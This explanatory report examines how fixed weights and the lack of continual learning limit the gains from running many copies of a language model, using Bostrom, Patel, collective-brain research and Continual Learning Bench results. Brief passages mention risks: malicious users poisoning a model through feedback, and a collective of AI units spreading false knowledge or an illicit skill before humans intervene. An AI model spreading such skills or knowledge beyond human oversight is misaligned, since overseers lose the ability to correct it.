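# How the lack of continual learning limits what copies of an AI model can do together

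## Copies of a model, and what happens to what each one learns

Continual learning is the ability to keep learning from experience, task after task, without losing earlier abilities. People do this at work, but most AI systems sold in 2026 do not. They are built on large language models, programs that developers train on enormous quantities of text. After release, a model's internals usually stay the same until the developer ships a new version. One trained model can run as thousands of copies at once, and many people who write about AI expect those copies, working together, to outperform any human organisation. The lack of continual learning gives some reason to doubt this, because part of what makes an organisation more capable than its members is what the members learn and tell one another.

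### Weights, instances and contexts

A neural network consists of simple units joined by a very large number of connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights start out random, and training repeatedly adjusts them until the network's output is useful. *Teaching AI to learn*, an introduction to continual learning from the AI news site Transformer, describes a model's knowledge as a snapshot of its current weights. Whatever the model retains about French grammar, tax law or programming is stored in those numbers. The weights are saved in a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it.

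An instance, or copy, of a model is one running session. A computer loads the weights, a person or another program supplies text, and the model produces text in reply, which may include commands to other software. All instances of a model share the same weights but differ in their context, the text an instance can read while it works, which includes its instructions, the documents someone has given it, the conversation so far, and the output of the commands it has run. When the session ends, the context disappears unless somebody saves it. Transformer puts the largest contexts at one to two million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and two million tokens is about 25 novels.

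Training a model is very expensive, but it happens once, because new instances don't have to be trained separately the way each new human expert does. Running each instance still takes computing power, memory and energy, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds communication and maintenance to the list. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload drops at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a workload that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a thousand dollars in ten years. They also calculate that if total effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more and better chips, keeps growing tenfold a year for a decade, ten billion instances could run for every one that can run today. They present this as an extrapolation,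 with wide error bars on each of its factors.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, distinguishes three things a person can choose to copy: the weights alone, the weights plus the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a context), or the whole conversation up to that point. The last option also copies everything the instance has picked up during its session, but the size of the context limits how much that can be. If a day's work fills 200,000 tokens, a two-million-token context has room for ten days of work, whether they come from one copy or from ten. A thousand copies would produce a thousand days of work every day, only ten of which would fit in one context.

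### One instance's working day

Suppose a firm uses an instance of a model to prepare its sales reports. The firm's orders are split between two tables because it bought a rival and never combined the records. In the older table, the "region" column holds warehouse codes, and cancelled orders have negative prices. None of this is documented, so the instance's first queries return absurd totals, and it spends forty minutes inspecting rows and retrying before it works out the layout. For the rest of the day its queries work on the first try, because the failed attempts and their explanation are all in its context. Researchers call this in-context learning, in which performance improves within a session while the model's weights stay the same.

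The session ends at six o'clock. The next morning, another instance starts with the same weights and an empty context, runs the same first query, and gets the same absurd total.

If the firm runs ten sessions a day for twenty working days, and each starts from nothing, the copies make the same discovery two hundred times. At forty minutes each, that takes about 133 hours. A new employee would lose forty minutes once and then tell a colleague. The waste grows in proportion to the number of copies, because each one has to make the discovery itself.

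The firm's obvious remedy is to have the instance write a note and put it into the next instance's context. Chat assistants that seem to remember their users work this way. Transformer explains that the assistant stores information from past chats in a separate database and consults it as it would an attached file. Telling the model that it did well does not change its weights.

*Learning on the Job* (2026), a paper on agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) with fixed weights, gives three reasons developers avoid updating the weights: updates require training infrastructure, new training may damage old abilities, and every update needs a fresh round of evaluation and safety checks. Many organisations lack the resources for this, so their agents do not improve at the job while in use. An article in Transformer adds a security reason: if every user's feedback altered the model,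 malicious users could teach it to be racist. Developers can update a model by continuing training from the existing weights and mixing in some older data to limit the damage, so the article overstates the difficulty when it claims that an update means retraining the model on everything it already learned plus the new material. Developers therefore keep weights fixed because of the expense and risk, and could choose to update them.

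There are experimental exceptions. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) covers a study from November 2026 in which Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues had a 27-billion-weight model edit some of its own weights. The best edit raised its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The newspaper found no independent replication. Each session also started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate from one session to the next as they would have to in continual learning.

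### Which kind of superintelligence copying supplies

The idea that copies could outdo human organisations owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms that an intellect far beyond the human level might take. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, a speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster, and a quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that are in practice beyond humans, much as human abilities are beyond other animals. The EA Forum's entry on collective superintelligence gives Bostrom's definition of the third form, a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance "across many very general domains vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system".

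Companies do not meet that definition's high bar, although AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* counts them as the closest existing thing. A company can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, because such work splits into pieces that one person can handle. But it cannot write an operating system in a minute, and AISafety.info guesses that ten thousand average physicists working together would not have come up with Einstein's theory of general relativity.

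Copying a model supplies only the collective form, because each copy runs no faster than the original and has no ideas the original could not have had. How much the extra copies help depends on the task. In the reading group's example of finding a fact on the internet, someone who thinks ten times faster finds it ten times sooner, but ten people searching in parallel are only a little faster than one.

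Bostrom illustrates the collective form with an imaginary planet, MegaEarth, which has our communication technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at the same time. Its inhabitants each spend a lifetime learning different things, and they write books. A data centre running a million instances of one model is different, because the instances start with the same knowledge, tend to make the same mistakes, and finish the day with the weights they started with. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the related point that parallel instances need not produce independent work, and concludes that the number of copies is a poor measure of capability.

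Bostrom's list of the advantages of digital minds, which AI Impacts reprints in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, has separate entries for duplicability and memory sharing. Duplicability means that software can fill whatever hardware is available with faithful copies. To illustrate memory sharing, he imagines a billion copies of one program that synchronise their databases at intervals, so that each copy has whatever any of them learned in the past hour. He also lists goal coordination, since a "copy clan" with a single shared goal would avoid much of the friction of human groups. Present models have duplicability, but their copies share much less of what they learn than the copies Bostrom imagines. The two advantages are easy to confuse because his imagined copies have both.

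### Learning as an update rule

A compact way to state what is missing comes from *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for agents that are supposed to improve with experience. Write θ for the model's weights, s for whatever the system stores outside the weights, and e for a batch of experience, such as records of what the agent did and the feedback it got. Learning is then an update rule U that takes the old weights, the old store and the new experience and returns new weights and a new store:

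$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

The subscript n numbers the updates. Experience can change θ, or s, or both. Developers change θ when they train a model, and a deployed model usually has θ fixed, so that the rule shrinks to

$$U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n) = (\theta_n, s_{n+1})$$

and all learning has to go through the store. In the furniture firm without notes, s does not change either, and the rule returns exactly what it received.

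*Memento-Skills* (2026) describes a working agent whose weights stay fixed. The agent looks in a library of stored skills for one that fits the task, carries it out, and uses the result to revise the library. Its behaviour changes because the text in its context is different the next time.

A store can grow without anything having been learned. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) requires stored changes to remain usable, to lead to better or better-adapted behaviour later, and not to needlessly damage abilities that are still useful. For example, the note "region means sales region" enlarges the furniture firm's store but makes its next report worse.

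The rule describes a single learner. In a group of N copies, copy i has its own experience $e^i$ and perhaps its own store $s^i$, while all copies share θ. Three things can then happen to what copy i learned, and people discussing AI memory often treat them as one.

- The system keeps it: $e^i$ changes $s^i$, and copy i's successor on the same job benefits. A private notes file does this.
- The system passes it on: $e^i$ changes $s^j$ for some other copy j, or goes straight into j's context as a message. A shared folder does this, provided that copy j finds the right file and makes use of it.
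- The developer improves the shared weights: $e^1$ to $e^N$ all feed into the next θ, and every instance that starts afterwards has the benefit without reading anything.

Copies of a model can share what they learn without keeping it. If two instances exchange messages during a joint task and then both shut down, neither retains anything from the exchange. A firm that trains a private version of a model on its own records does store that experience in the weights, but other customers' instances don't benefit. Training the common weights on what all the copies did would keep the learning and spread it in one step. It would also make every copy more capable, so a group that did this well would benefit from the quality of its copies as well as their number.

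### The argument in five steps

The case that the lack of continual learning shrinks the benefit of copying runs as follows.

1. Copying multiplies workers.
2. Much of a group's advantage over its members comes from pooling what they learn, that is, from making what one has learned available to all.
3. Deployed models neither keep nor share much of what they learn.
4. The available substitutes, such as written notes and occasional retraining, carry too little across.
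5. So copying delivers less collective superintelligence than promised.

Hardly anyone disputes that copying a model produces more workers, but each copy also needs local information, tools and permissions, which do not come with the weights.

The claim about pooling is easier to dispute. It generalises from human groups, whose members each know little and rely on others for most of what they need. A model's weights already contain more general knowledge than any firm's staff, so its copies might have less to gain from one another. Transformer quotes two commentators who take roughly this view. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects that further scaling of existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz holds that models stuck near current levels without continual learning would still transform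 the world. But more general knowledge would not have helped the instance at the furniture firm, because no amount of training on public text would have taught it what the "region" column meant.

Whether deployed copies of a model keep and share what they learn depends on the timescale. Over a day, if nobody takes notes, they do not. Over a year, the developer will probably have released a new model, and its training may have included some of what earlier copies did. We can measure the delay between one copy learning something and the rest having it. In Bostrom's scenario, the delay is an hour. If copies share experience only through new releases, and a release comes every four months, the delay is close to 2,900 hours, and the new model learns only from the experience that the developer chose to train on.

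Most of the disagreement is about how well notes can substitute for continual learning. An instance can describe the layout of two database tables in three sentences, and any instance that reads the description will know the layout equally well. Other things people learn at work are much harder to write down, such as a feel for which customers will pay late or which of a program's warnings matter. If most of what a job teaches is as easy to write down as the table layout, notes are enough and the argument fails at this step. But if most of it is more like a feel for customers, notes will lose a lot of it, and only a change to the weights is likely to pass it on to other copies.

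Copies of a model could be very powerful without continual learning, though less so than if they had it. Forgetting hardly matters when a thousand instances each translate an unrelated document, because no instance needs what another found out. It matters much more when the instances run one company for a year, because much of what they need in December is what some of them found out in March.

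## Why a group gains more when its members pool what they learn

The argument of this report depends on pooling adding a lot to a group, because otherwise copies that forget would lose little. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, makes a bold case that pooling adds a great deal. He developed the essay with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, two forecasters of AI progress. Patel imagines a company in which AGIs, meaning AI systems that can do basically anything a person can, hold every job up to chief executive. He thinks most people focus on how clever one such system would be and overlook what a company could do with workers it can copy and merge. He does not put much weight on the details and says he is "25% sure this roughly describes how firms of AGIs will actually work".

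### The automated firm

Patel begins with hiring. Firms today spend years finding and training good people, whereas a firm of AIs could copy its best worker as often as its computers allowed. His example is Google with a million engineers as good as Jeff Dean, one of its most admired programmers, each with his judgment and tacit knowledge (know-how that is hard to put into words). Thousands of copies would share the cost of one training run, so the firm could afford to train them far more deeply than any person, with a doctorate in every relevant field. It could also make a thousand copies of a team that works well together and give each copy its own project. Copies of the chief executive could review every code change and answer every customer's message.

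Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, knows the company through dashboards and summaries. Patel imagines replacing him with "mega-Sundar", a central AI that sends out smaller, specialised copies of itself and merges back what they learn from every customer conversation and engineering decision. He compares this to Tesla, whose driving software learns from the records of millions of cars. The central AI might take in these lessons as written summaries, internal states or edits to particular weights, and Patel does not choose between these methods.

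Patel also argues that copies would communicate with almost no misunderstanding. Today's models mostly exchange text, but he expects future ones to send each other latent representations, the long lists of numbers that a network computes internally before it turns them into words. An exact copy could read these directly. In a footnote, he considers the opposite view, that a firm might want its copies to keep using words or some other limited code because this forces the sender to compress a thought into an insight.

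The last step in Patel's argument is selection. He quotes at length the essayist Gwern Branwen, who asks why the best corporations don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen answers that corporations consist of people, who can't be copied. An automated firm could copy itself, and the copies would keep whatever made it successful.

These steps need different amounts of learning. A million Jeff Deans require only fixed weights that already hold Dean's abilities. Mega-Sundar requires weights that change with experience, or an equally good substitute, and Patel assumes this rather than arguing for it. Even the million Deans depend on some learning on the job, because Dean gained his tacit knowledge of Google's systems by building them, and somebody has to get that knowledge into the weights once before anyone can copy it.

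Erdil emphasizes that single occasion. In a later conversation with Patel and Besiroglu, he says AI systems have a massive advantage over humans because they have to learn only once. Copies of today's models already have this advantage. Whether they also need to pool what they learn after the training run depends on how much is left to learn.

### Collective brains

Patel takes his theory of why pooling matters from Joseph Henrich, who studies how culture evolves. *Innovation in the collective brain* (Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2016) compares a society to a brain whose neurons are people. Inventions come from lucky accidents, small improvements and new combinations of old ideas. No one could recreate the technology around them in a lifetime. How fast a society innovates depends on how many people it connects (sociality), how faithfully they learn from one another (transmission fidelity) and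 how much they differ (cultural variance).

Some of the evidence is historical. Several people invented the telephone and calculus independently, which suggests that the ideas they needed were already circulating. *What Makes Us Smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) cites work by Winkler and colleagues, who matched American patents to census records from 1880 to 1940. Counties with more people produced more patents per head, and the effect was larger where surnames were more varied. People with the same surname also patented more in more diverse counties. If this is right, belonging to a larger and more varied group makes each person more inventive.

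Fidelity, or how accurately learners copy one another, seems to matter most for whether knowledge accumulates at all. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* describes a computer simulation in which animals that already learned from one another evolved to rely on social learning under a wide range of conditions once fidelity passed 0.85, where 1 is perfect copying. When the animals began as solitary learners, the threshold rose to nearly 1, though the researchers had deliberately made conditions hard for social learning and warn that this may exaggerate the result. Such thresholds are plausible because losses compound. If a technique passes through ten people in turn and each keeps 85% of it, about a fifth survives, compared with about 90% if each keeps 99%.

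A million instances with fixed weights would be as large a group as the theory requires, and they would share with perfect fidelity everything that training put into the weights, which no school achieves. But each instance would pass on what it finds out at work badly or not at all. The theory has limits for humans too, since *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* (Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues, 2022) points out that a larger group has no advantage on skills simple enough for one person to work out alone.

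Engineers have proposed machines that would pool what they learn at work. Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues (2024), in *A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge*, want many separate units, such as robots, phones or spacecraft, that each keep learning throughout their working lives and exchange what they learn. Each unit would need to

- combine what it learns itself with what it receives from others, without forgetting;
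- reuse old knowledge to learn new tasks faster;
- request particular knowledge from other units, or send it;
- organise all this without a central authority.

The units could exchange raw data, task descriptions, whole sets of weights or small detachable parts of a neural network. A unit could broadcast each discovery immediately, which reaches every other unit but floods the communication network as more units join. It could instead share a discovery only when another unit asks, which saves bandwidth but lets useful discoveries go unnoticed. Some of the methods that Soltoggio and colleagues review transfer a small set of weights that works only if sender and receiver have the same underlying neural network, as copies of one model do.

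The proposal has no central model like the mega-Sundar. Soltoggio and colleagues count this as a safety feature, because the loss or error of one unit does less damage than the failure of a central model. They also warn that a malicious unit could pass on false knowledge, and that an illicit skill could spread through the whole collective before any human intervened. They review small working prototypes, but say the performance curves in their paper are fictional illustrations of what they hope to see. They suggest measuring success by how much better n units do than one in a given time, and how much sooner they reach a given level of performance.

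### A thousand copies on a learning curve

A simple model gives a feel for how large the gain from pooling could be. Suppose that a task costs one unit of effort the first time, and that every doubling of experience cuts the cost by 20%. The nth task then costs

$$c(n) = n^{-0.322}$$

because $2^{-0.322} = 0.8$. The second task costs 0.8, the fourth 0.64 and the hundredth 0.23. Now let 1,000 copies of a model do 100 tasks each.

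If nobody learns anything, every task costs 1. If each copy learns only from its own tasks, the average cost is

$$\frac{1}{100}\sum_{n=1}^{100} n^{-0.322} = \frac{32.6}{100} \approx 0.33$$

If instead the copies work in rounds of one task each and pool everything after each round, then round r begins with 1,000(r − 1) tasks of shared experience, and the average is

$$\frac{1}{100}\left[1 + \sum_{r=2}^{100} \big(1000(r-1)+1\big)^{-0.322}\right] = \frac{4.5}{100} \approx 0.045$$

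The first round, when there is nothing to share yet, accounts for more than a fifth of that total. By the second round, the loss has dropped to 0.11. The same calculation applies to copies that learn alone for a while and pool what they learn less often.

| How the 1,000 copies learn | Average cost per task |
|---|---|
| Nobody learns | 1 |
| Each copy learns alone | 0.33 |
| Each learns alone, and all pool once, after 50 tasks | 0.22 |
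| Each learns alone, and all pool after every 10 tasks | 0.093 |
| All pool after every task | 0.045 |

Copies that each learn only from their own tasks need a third as much effort as copies that don't learn, and copies that also pool what they learn after every task need 1/22 as much. Copies that pool only after every ten tasks need twice as much effort as those that pool after each one, but they still get about five-sixths of the further reduction from pooling after every task.

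The model assumes that all the tasks are of one kind, that pooling is free, that costs can fall towards zero, and that a lesson from another copy is worth as much as one's own. The last assumption is doubtful for identical copies, since a thousand of them trying the same thing in the same way may learn one lesson a thousand times. But pooling still helps when much of the shared experience is wasted. If only a tenth of other copies' experience counts, the average cost with pooling after every task is about 0.083. If only a hundredth counts, it is 0.16, which is still half the average cost for copies that learn alone. Lossy sharing is therefore much better than none as long as the amount of experience is what matters, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes written notes will be enough.

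The most important assumption is that the copies start from nothing. In practice, a model already has a great deal of relevant practice from training. Suppose this is worth 10,000 tasks to each copy, and the cost at that point is 1. If a copy then does 100 more tasks and learns only from those, its cost falls to $(10{,}100/10{,}000)^{-0.322} = 0.997$, a cut of about 0.3%, so it loses almost nothing by forgetting them. If the thousand copies pool their 100,000 tasks, the cost falls to $(110{,}000/10{,}000)^{-0.322} = 0.46$, a cut of about 54%.

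In general, a head start of H tasks and E further tasks of pooled experience bring the cost down to

$$\left(1 + \frac{E}{H}\right)^{-0.322}$$

of what it was, so what counts is how large the new experience is compared with the old. With 100 tasks per copy and the same head start, a hundred copies that pool would cut the cost by 20%, and a million copies would cut it by 95%. The lack of learning therefore hardly shows when someone tests one copy by itself. It takes away something that only a large group could have had, and the larger the group, the more it takes away.

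Pooling gives copying increasing returns to scale. A thousand copies that never learn do a thousand times the work of one, but if they pool what they learn, by the end of the run they do as much as about 2,160 copies that never learned. When the pooled experience far exceeds the head start, each doubling of the number of copies multiplies the group's output by about 2.5, because there are twice as many workers and each task takes a fifth less time. Erdil makes a related point about training in his conversation with Patel. A firm with twice as many chips can run twice as many copies and also train a better model, so it gets more than twice the work.

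The 10,000 figure is invented, and the true one must differ by orders of magnitude from job to job. If training gives a model the equivalent of a million tasks of experience, as it might for writing code in a popular programming language, then even 100,000 pooled tasks cut the cost by only 3%. If training gives it no relevant experience, as with a company's undocumented software, the table applies. People who expect larger models to manage without continual learning and people who think it is indispensable may just be thinking of different jobs.

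### Work that does not follow the curve

Some knowledge comes all at once. After an instance has worked out what the "region" column means, further experience teaches it nothing more about that column. If a thousand copies work for that firm, pooling means only one of them has to make the discovery. But if each copy works for a different firm, the discovery is useless to the other 999, and sharing it might reveal a customer's business. *XferAgent* (2026) describes a system for sharing experience between agents built on different models. The system removes task-specific details before sharing anything, which limits leaks, though without a formal guarantee of privacy, and means that only general lessons are shared. "Check how cancelled orders are recorded before adding up sales" could help every firm, but the meaning of one column has to stay in a store at the firm that owns it. It matters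 far more that the firm's own copies keep such facts than that copies elsewhere receive them.

Other skills can improve only so far. Suppose that 30% of the time a task takes is fixed, perhaps because the copy has to wait for a slow test to finish, and only the rest follows the curve. The average time is then 0.53 for copies that learn alone and 0.33 for copies that pool after every task, so pooling makes the work 1.6 times faster, compared with seven times faster when none of the time is fixed. Soltoggio and colleagues expect the advantage of pooling to shrink over time too, because the single learner catches up once the collective has learned every task there is. Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, found this pattern in a controlled test where ten simulated players chose 100 times among 25 options with unknown average payoffs. A simple algorithm that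 could see other players' last choices earned reliably more than one that could not, but mostly because it found good options sooner. By the end, the solitary version was doing nearly as well as possible.

A changing environment restores the advantage, provided that pooling is quick. Suppose that, in the original model, everything the copies know becomes obsolete after every tenth task. Solitary learners then spend 0.63 on average, and copies that pool after each task spend 0.16, about a quarter as much. Copies that pool only after every tenth task also spend 0.63, because what they share is already obsolete. In Jha and colleagues' test, the algorithm's gain from watching others held up when the payoffs changed every 25 rounds but weakened when they changed every 10. Computer security is one of the uses that Soltoggio and colleagues propose. A machine that meets a new attack works out a defence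 and sends it to all the others before the attacker reaches them. Waiting for the next model release, months later, would be too slow.

Pooling looks least important for a one-off proof, because nobody needs to prove a theorem twice. Copies help by making more attempts, even if they learn nothing. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the proof and the attempts are independent, a thousand copies have a 63% chance between them. Correlated errors, where the copies fail for the same reason, lower the true figure. But a long proof has many steps, and copies can save each other time by sharing the lemmas they find and the dead ends they hit. Jha and colleagues mention that OpenAI coordinated roughly 10,000 agents in its work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A group like that has to share results while it works, which it can do through messages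 and files. Its members don't need to remember those results the following year, unless the next theorem is similar enough for the experience to help.

### When everyone knows the same thing

People who share everything become alike, a cost that is central to the collective-brain theory but missing from the learning curve. According to Henrich and Muthukrishna, a bigger population is generally better, but innovation slows when people are connected beyond an optimal degree. Many problems have several solutions, and each takes a long series of improvements to reach. In a tightly connected group, one early solution spreads to everyone and gets all the improvements, so a better alternative looks worse because nobody has worked on it yet. Their example is the electric car, which made up more than a third of American car production in 1900 but almost disappeared for a century after Ford brought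 out the Model T. The example is imperfect, since batteries were poor for most of that century, but the mechanism does not depend on it.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues model a group in which each person has limited brain capacity to divide among many fields. Specialists become highly skilled but coordinate badly because they have little in common, while generalists understand one another but know little about any one field. Copies of one AI model partly escape this trade-off because their weights hold broad knowledge of many fields, so they can coordinate easily without being shallow. But because they begin alike, two copies have less to offer each other than a chemist and a lawyer would, unless their work has taught them different things. That is a reason to want them to learn on the job, and also a reason not to make them identical again every evening.

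Jha and colleagues then tested this with language models. Groups of five agents improved written instructions, known as skill files, for tasks in which an answer had to satisfy several conditions. In some groups, agents could copy one another's files. Copying gave no clear gain in accuracy for either of the two models they tried when groups used the same total number of tokens. It did narrow the search, since with one model, GPT-OSS-120B, a group's five final skill files all descended from a single first revision when agents could copy, compared with nearly five separate first revisions on average when they could not.

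This is evidence against a naive version of the claim about pooling, but only weak evidence against the general one. All the agents practised on the same hundred examples, so copying a file gave them the results of another agent's search but no new experience, whereas a thousand instances at work meet different situations. The agents also handled copying badly. In the simpler game with 25 options, some models used so many tokens deciding whom to imitate that they had too few left to act. When Jha and colleagues let a fixed rule decide when to copy, or even chose at random, the groups reached accuracy within about one percentage point of a strong solitary method and used less than a quarter as many tokens to learn. Part of that reduction, though, came from skipping the tests that each new revision requires.

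How often and how much agents share seems to matter more than whether they share. Jha and colleagues let agents running the other model, GLM-5.3-Flash, look at their peers' work exactly four times. Agents whose looks were spread over the whole run did 2.4 percentage points better than those whose looks all came early, because their peers had had time to produce something worth copying. They also finished 3 points ahead of agents that worked alone. *Sharing is Caring* (2025) reports a similar balance for models still in training. Groups that mixed members' own attempts with those of other members beat a baseline with no sharing. An even split earned the highest total reward, 1,093, compared with 946 when three-quarters of the attempts came from others and 854 when a quarter did. A firm that runs copies can act on this more easily than a human society can, because it can decide which teams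 hear from which others, and when. The need for diversity is therefore a reason to pool more slowly and selectively, but it leaves most of the benefit in place.

Outside feedback is harder to arrange. Pooling spreads mistakes as efficiently as discoveries, and a thousand copies that have all read the same false note will agree with one another. Soltoggio and colleagues suggest that each unit test what it receives before using it, which works where a test exists. For a whole firm, Patel follows Gwern in arguing that internal planning needs an outside measure of success, which profit and loss provide in a market economy. A firm that grows too large risks planning by standards that no longer match what customers want, which is one reason Patel doubts that a single automated firm would take over the whole economy. Shareholders would be the outsiders best placed to notice the problem, but he expects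 them to know roughly nothing about the business, even though its AI workers would know everything about it.

Markets also give slow feedback. If copies pool what they learn every hour and the firm sees its results every quarter, the copies can share a wrong belief about customers more than two thousand times before sales figures show the error.

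## How much deployed models improve with experience

Copies can only pool what they have learned, so the benefit of pooling depends on how much a single copy learns on the job. Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, claims that a model learns during a session and then loses what it learned. When he writes an essay with a model, passage by passage, its suggestions for the first few paragraphs are bad. After he rewrites a paragraph himself and shows it the result, the suggestions start to be good, but the model's grasp of his preferences and style "is lost by the end of the session".

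Patel estimated that he had spent more than a hundred hours trying to build small tools for his podcast, to do jobs like tidying transcripts and picking clips to post. He rated the models five out of ten at this work and kept hiring people for it. His editors became extremely good by noticing many small things about what he and his audience liked. He thinks people are useful mainly because they build up context and learn from their failures, and less because of raw intelligence. He also doubts that written instructions can replace practice, and compares this to teaching a child the saxophone from notes on another child's mistakes.

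With fixed weights and no saved context, that loss is certain, but its size is less obvious. Patel's evidence was one user's experience with mid-2025 models. Researchers have since built tests that measure how much models improve with experience.

### The same questions with and without a past

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, built the test that fits Patel's claim most closely. Each of its six tasks is a sequence of related problems from a different domain:

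- finding the occupied channels in a radio band from 90 successive scans;
- fixing 19 bugs in two open-source Python projects;
- estimating survival rates for a fictional disease, in 20 rounds, from five studies that each cover a biased sample of patients;
- answering 40 questions about an unfamiliar database;
- playing 120 hands of poker against opponents with fixed habits;
- forecasting a furniture retailer's demand over 12 simulated years.

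Every task has hidden regularities, such as an opponent's habits, that a model cannot know from training but can learn from earlier problems. Two or three experts in each domain checked that the work was realistic and that experience would help.

The database task closely resembles the sales reports at the furniture firm. The database holds Amazon product reviews for office products, electronics and musical instruments. Asawa and colleagues abbreviated the column names (a verified purchase is "vrf"), stored electronics prices in cents and the other prices in dollars, and added misleading columns. An agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A wrong answer earns nothing, and a right answer after q queries earns

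$$r = 1 - \frac{q}{15}$$

so an agent that needs three queries to find its way around earns 0.8, and one that already knows where to look and needs a single query earns 0.93.

After question 20 the database changes, as company databases do. A new column with updated electronics prices appears beside the old one. The table of musical-instrument attributes gets the suffix "_legacy" and loses some rows, and a new table replaces it. A query on the old price column still runs without an error but returns an outdated price. An agent that relies on what it learned in the first half will keep giving wrong answers unless it checks for changes.

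Asawa and colleagues compare each system with itself. In one condition the system keeps its history from problem to problem. In the other, everything resets before each problem, as if every question arrived in a new session. The difference in reward is the gain. A model that is simply good at databases does well in both conditions and shows no gain. Because the six tasks use different scales, Asawa and colleagues divide the gain by the room for improvement:

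$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}_{\text{history}} - \bar{r}_{\text{reset}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}_{\text{reset}}}$$

The first two symbols stand for the average reward in each condition, and $r_{\max}$ for the highest average reward that Asawa and colleagues think a system could reach. On the database task, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 0.551 with its history and 0.205 without it. Since $r_{\max}$ is 1, its normalised gain is 0.346/0.795, or 43.6%. The system would lose this gain if its session ended after every question, so the formula measures the loss that Patel describes.

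### How much the systems gained

The simplest system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history left in the context, did best, with an average gain of 25.4% over the six tasks. The other systems cut the history down in some way. Claude Code summarises it when the context fills up, a notepad system has the model keep its own notes, Mem0 extracts facts and fetches the ten most relevant, and ACE maintains a "playbook" of lessons. The table gives the normalised gain for five of the twelve systems. The single-task figures come from applying the formula to the reward totals that Asawa and colleagues published.

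| Task | Full history (Sonnet 4.6) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | Notepad (Sonnet 4.6) | Mem0 (GPT-5.4) | ACE (GPT-5.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio channels | 24% | 35% | 23% | 20% | 0% |
| Bug fixes | 23% | 6% | 8% | 27% | 18% |
| Patient survival | 7% | −13% | 16% | −3% | 13% |
| Database | 25% | 44% | 11% | 36% | 7% |
| Poker | 3% | 7% | −25% | −2% | 0% |
| Sales forecasts | 71% | 65% | 75% | 42% | 13% |
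| **Average** | 25.4% | 23.9% | 18.2% | 20.2% | 8.6% |
| Cost of a full run | $30.4 | $38.6 | $31.5 | $18.3 | $62.8 |

Nearly half of the best system's average comes from the sales forecasts. Without that task, the full-history, Claude Code and Mem0 systems would each average about 16%. The retailer in the task gives the agent only one store's sales for the past year and discards older records. An agent that resets has to use that one year of data to forecast five years ahead for three cities, while an agent with a history can save each year's file and fit a model to all of them. So a good part of what the benchmark counts as learning on this task is just keeping old data. Any other copy could use a file of past sales equally well, and no information would be lost in passing it on.

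In poker, by contrast, Sonnet 4.6 gained little from experience. One opponent calls every bet and never bluffs, a habit that fits in one line of notes and that poker books explain how to exploit. With its full history, the model won 340 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand) over 120 hands, compared with 317 when it reset before every hand, a difference about the size of the sampling error. It made little use of the earlier hands even though all of them were still in its context, so a shared record of what a thousand copies had seen would not fix the problem.

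Notes could also hurt performance. The same model with a notepad won 115 big blinds, a little over a third of what it won with no memory. The opponent changes four times during the run, and advice that wins against one type of player loses against another. Asawa and colleagues attribute such losses to stale beliefs and unsupported generalisations.

*Continual Learning Bench* concludes that keeping the full history beats dedicated memory systems. Its results for ACE support this, since ACE cost more than any other system and gained little. But Mem0 matched full history when both used GPT-5.4, gaining 20.2% against 20.1% for almost the same money. The 95% confidence intervals run from 21.8% to 29.0% for Sonnet 4.6 with full history, from 18.2% to 29.6% for Claude Code and from 14.3% to 26.1% for Mem0, so a repeat of the experiment could easily reorder them. Snorkel AI, which helped build the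 test, keeps a leaderboard whose figures differ somewhat from the paper's and put Mem0 ahead of full history with GPT-5.4, at 22.4% against 18.9%. In both the paper and the leaderboard, every system gains something on average, but none captures much more than a quarter of the available room for improvement.

That quarter is probably higher than it would be in a similar test of ordinary work, because Asawa and colleagues included only tasks on which a system starts far below the maximum and cannot make up the difference with what it learned in training. The model's head start on such tasks is close to zero, so experience has the most to add.

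### Keeping old lessons and taking in new ones

Continual learning researchers have long distinguished stability, the ability to keep and reuse earlier knowledge, from plasticity, the ability to learn something new. Improving one often reduces the other. Asawa and colleagues measure both by dividing each task at the points where conditions change, such as the database migration or the arrival of a new poker opponent. The gain on the first problem after a change counts towards stability, because the system has only its earlier experience to draw on. The gain on the problems that follow counts towards plasticity, because the system has by then seen how the new conditions work. The two gains, weighted by the number of problems of each kind, add up to the normalised gain.

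Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable system but adapted less well to new information. The full-history setup and Claude Code adapted best. Both ACE and GPT-5.4 with its full history showed almost no stability, so their gains came from seeing the same conditions repeatedly, and their performance fell whenever conditions changed.

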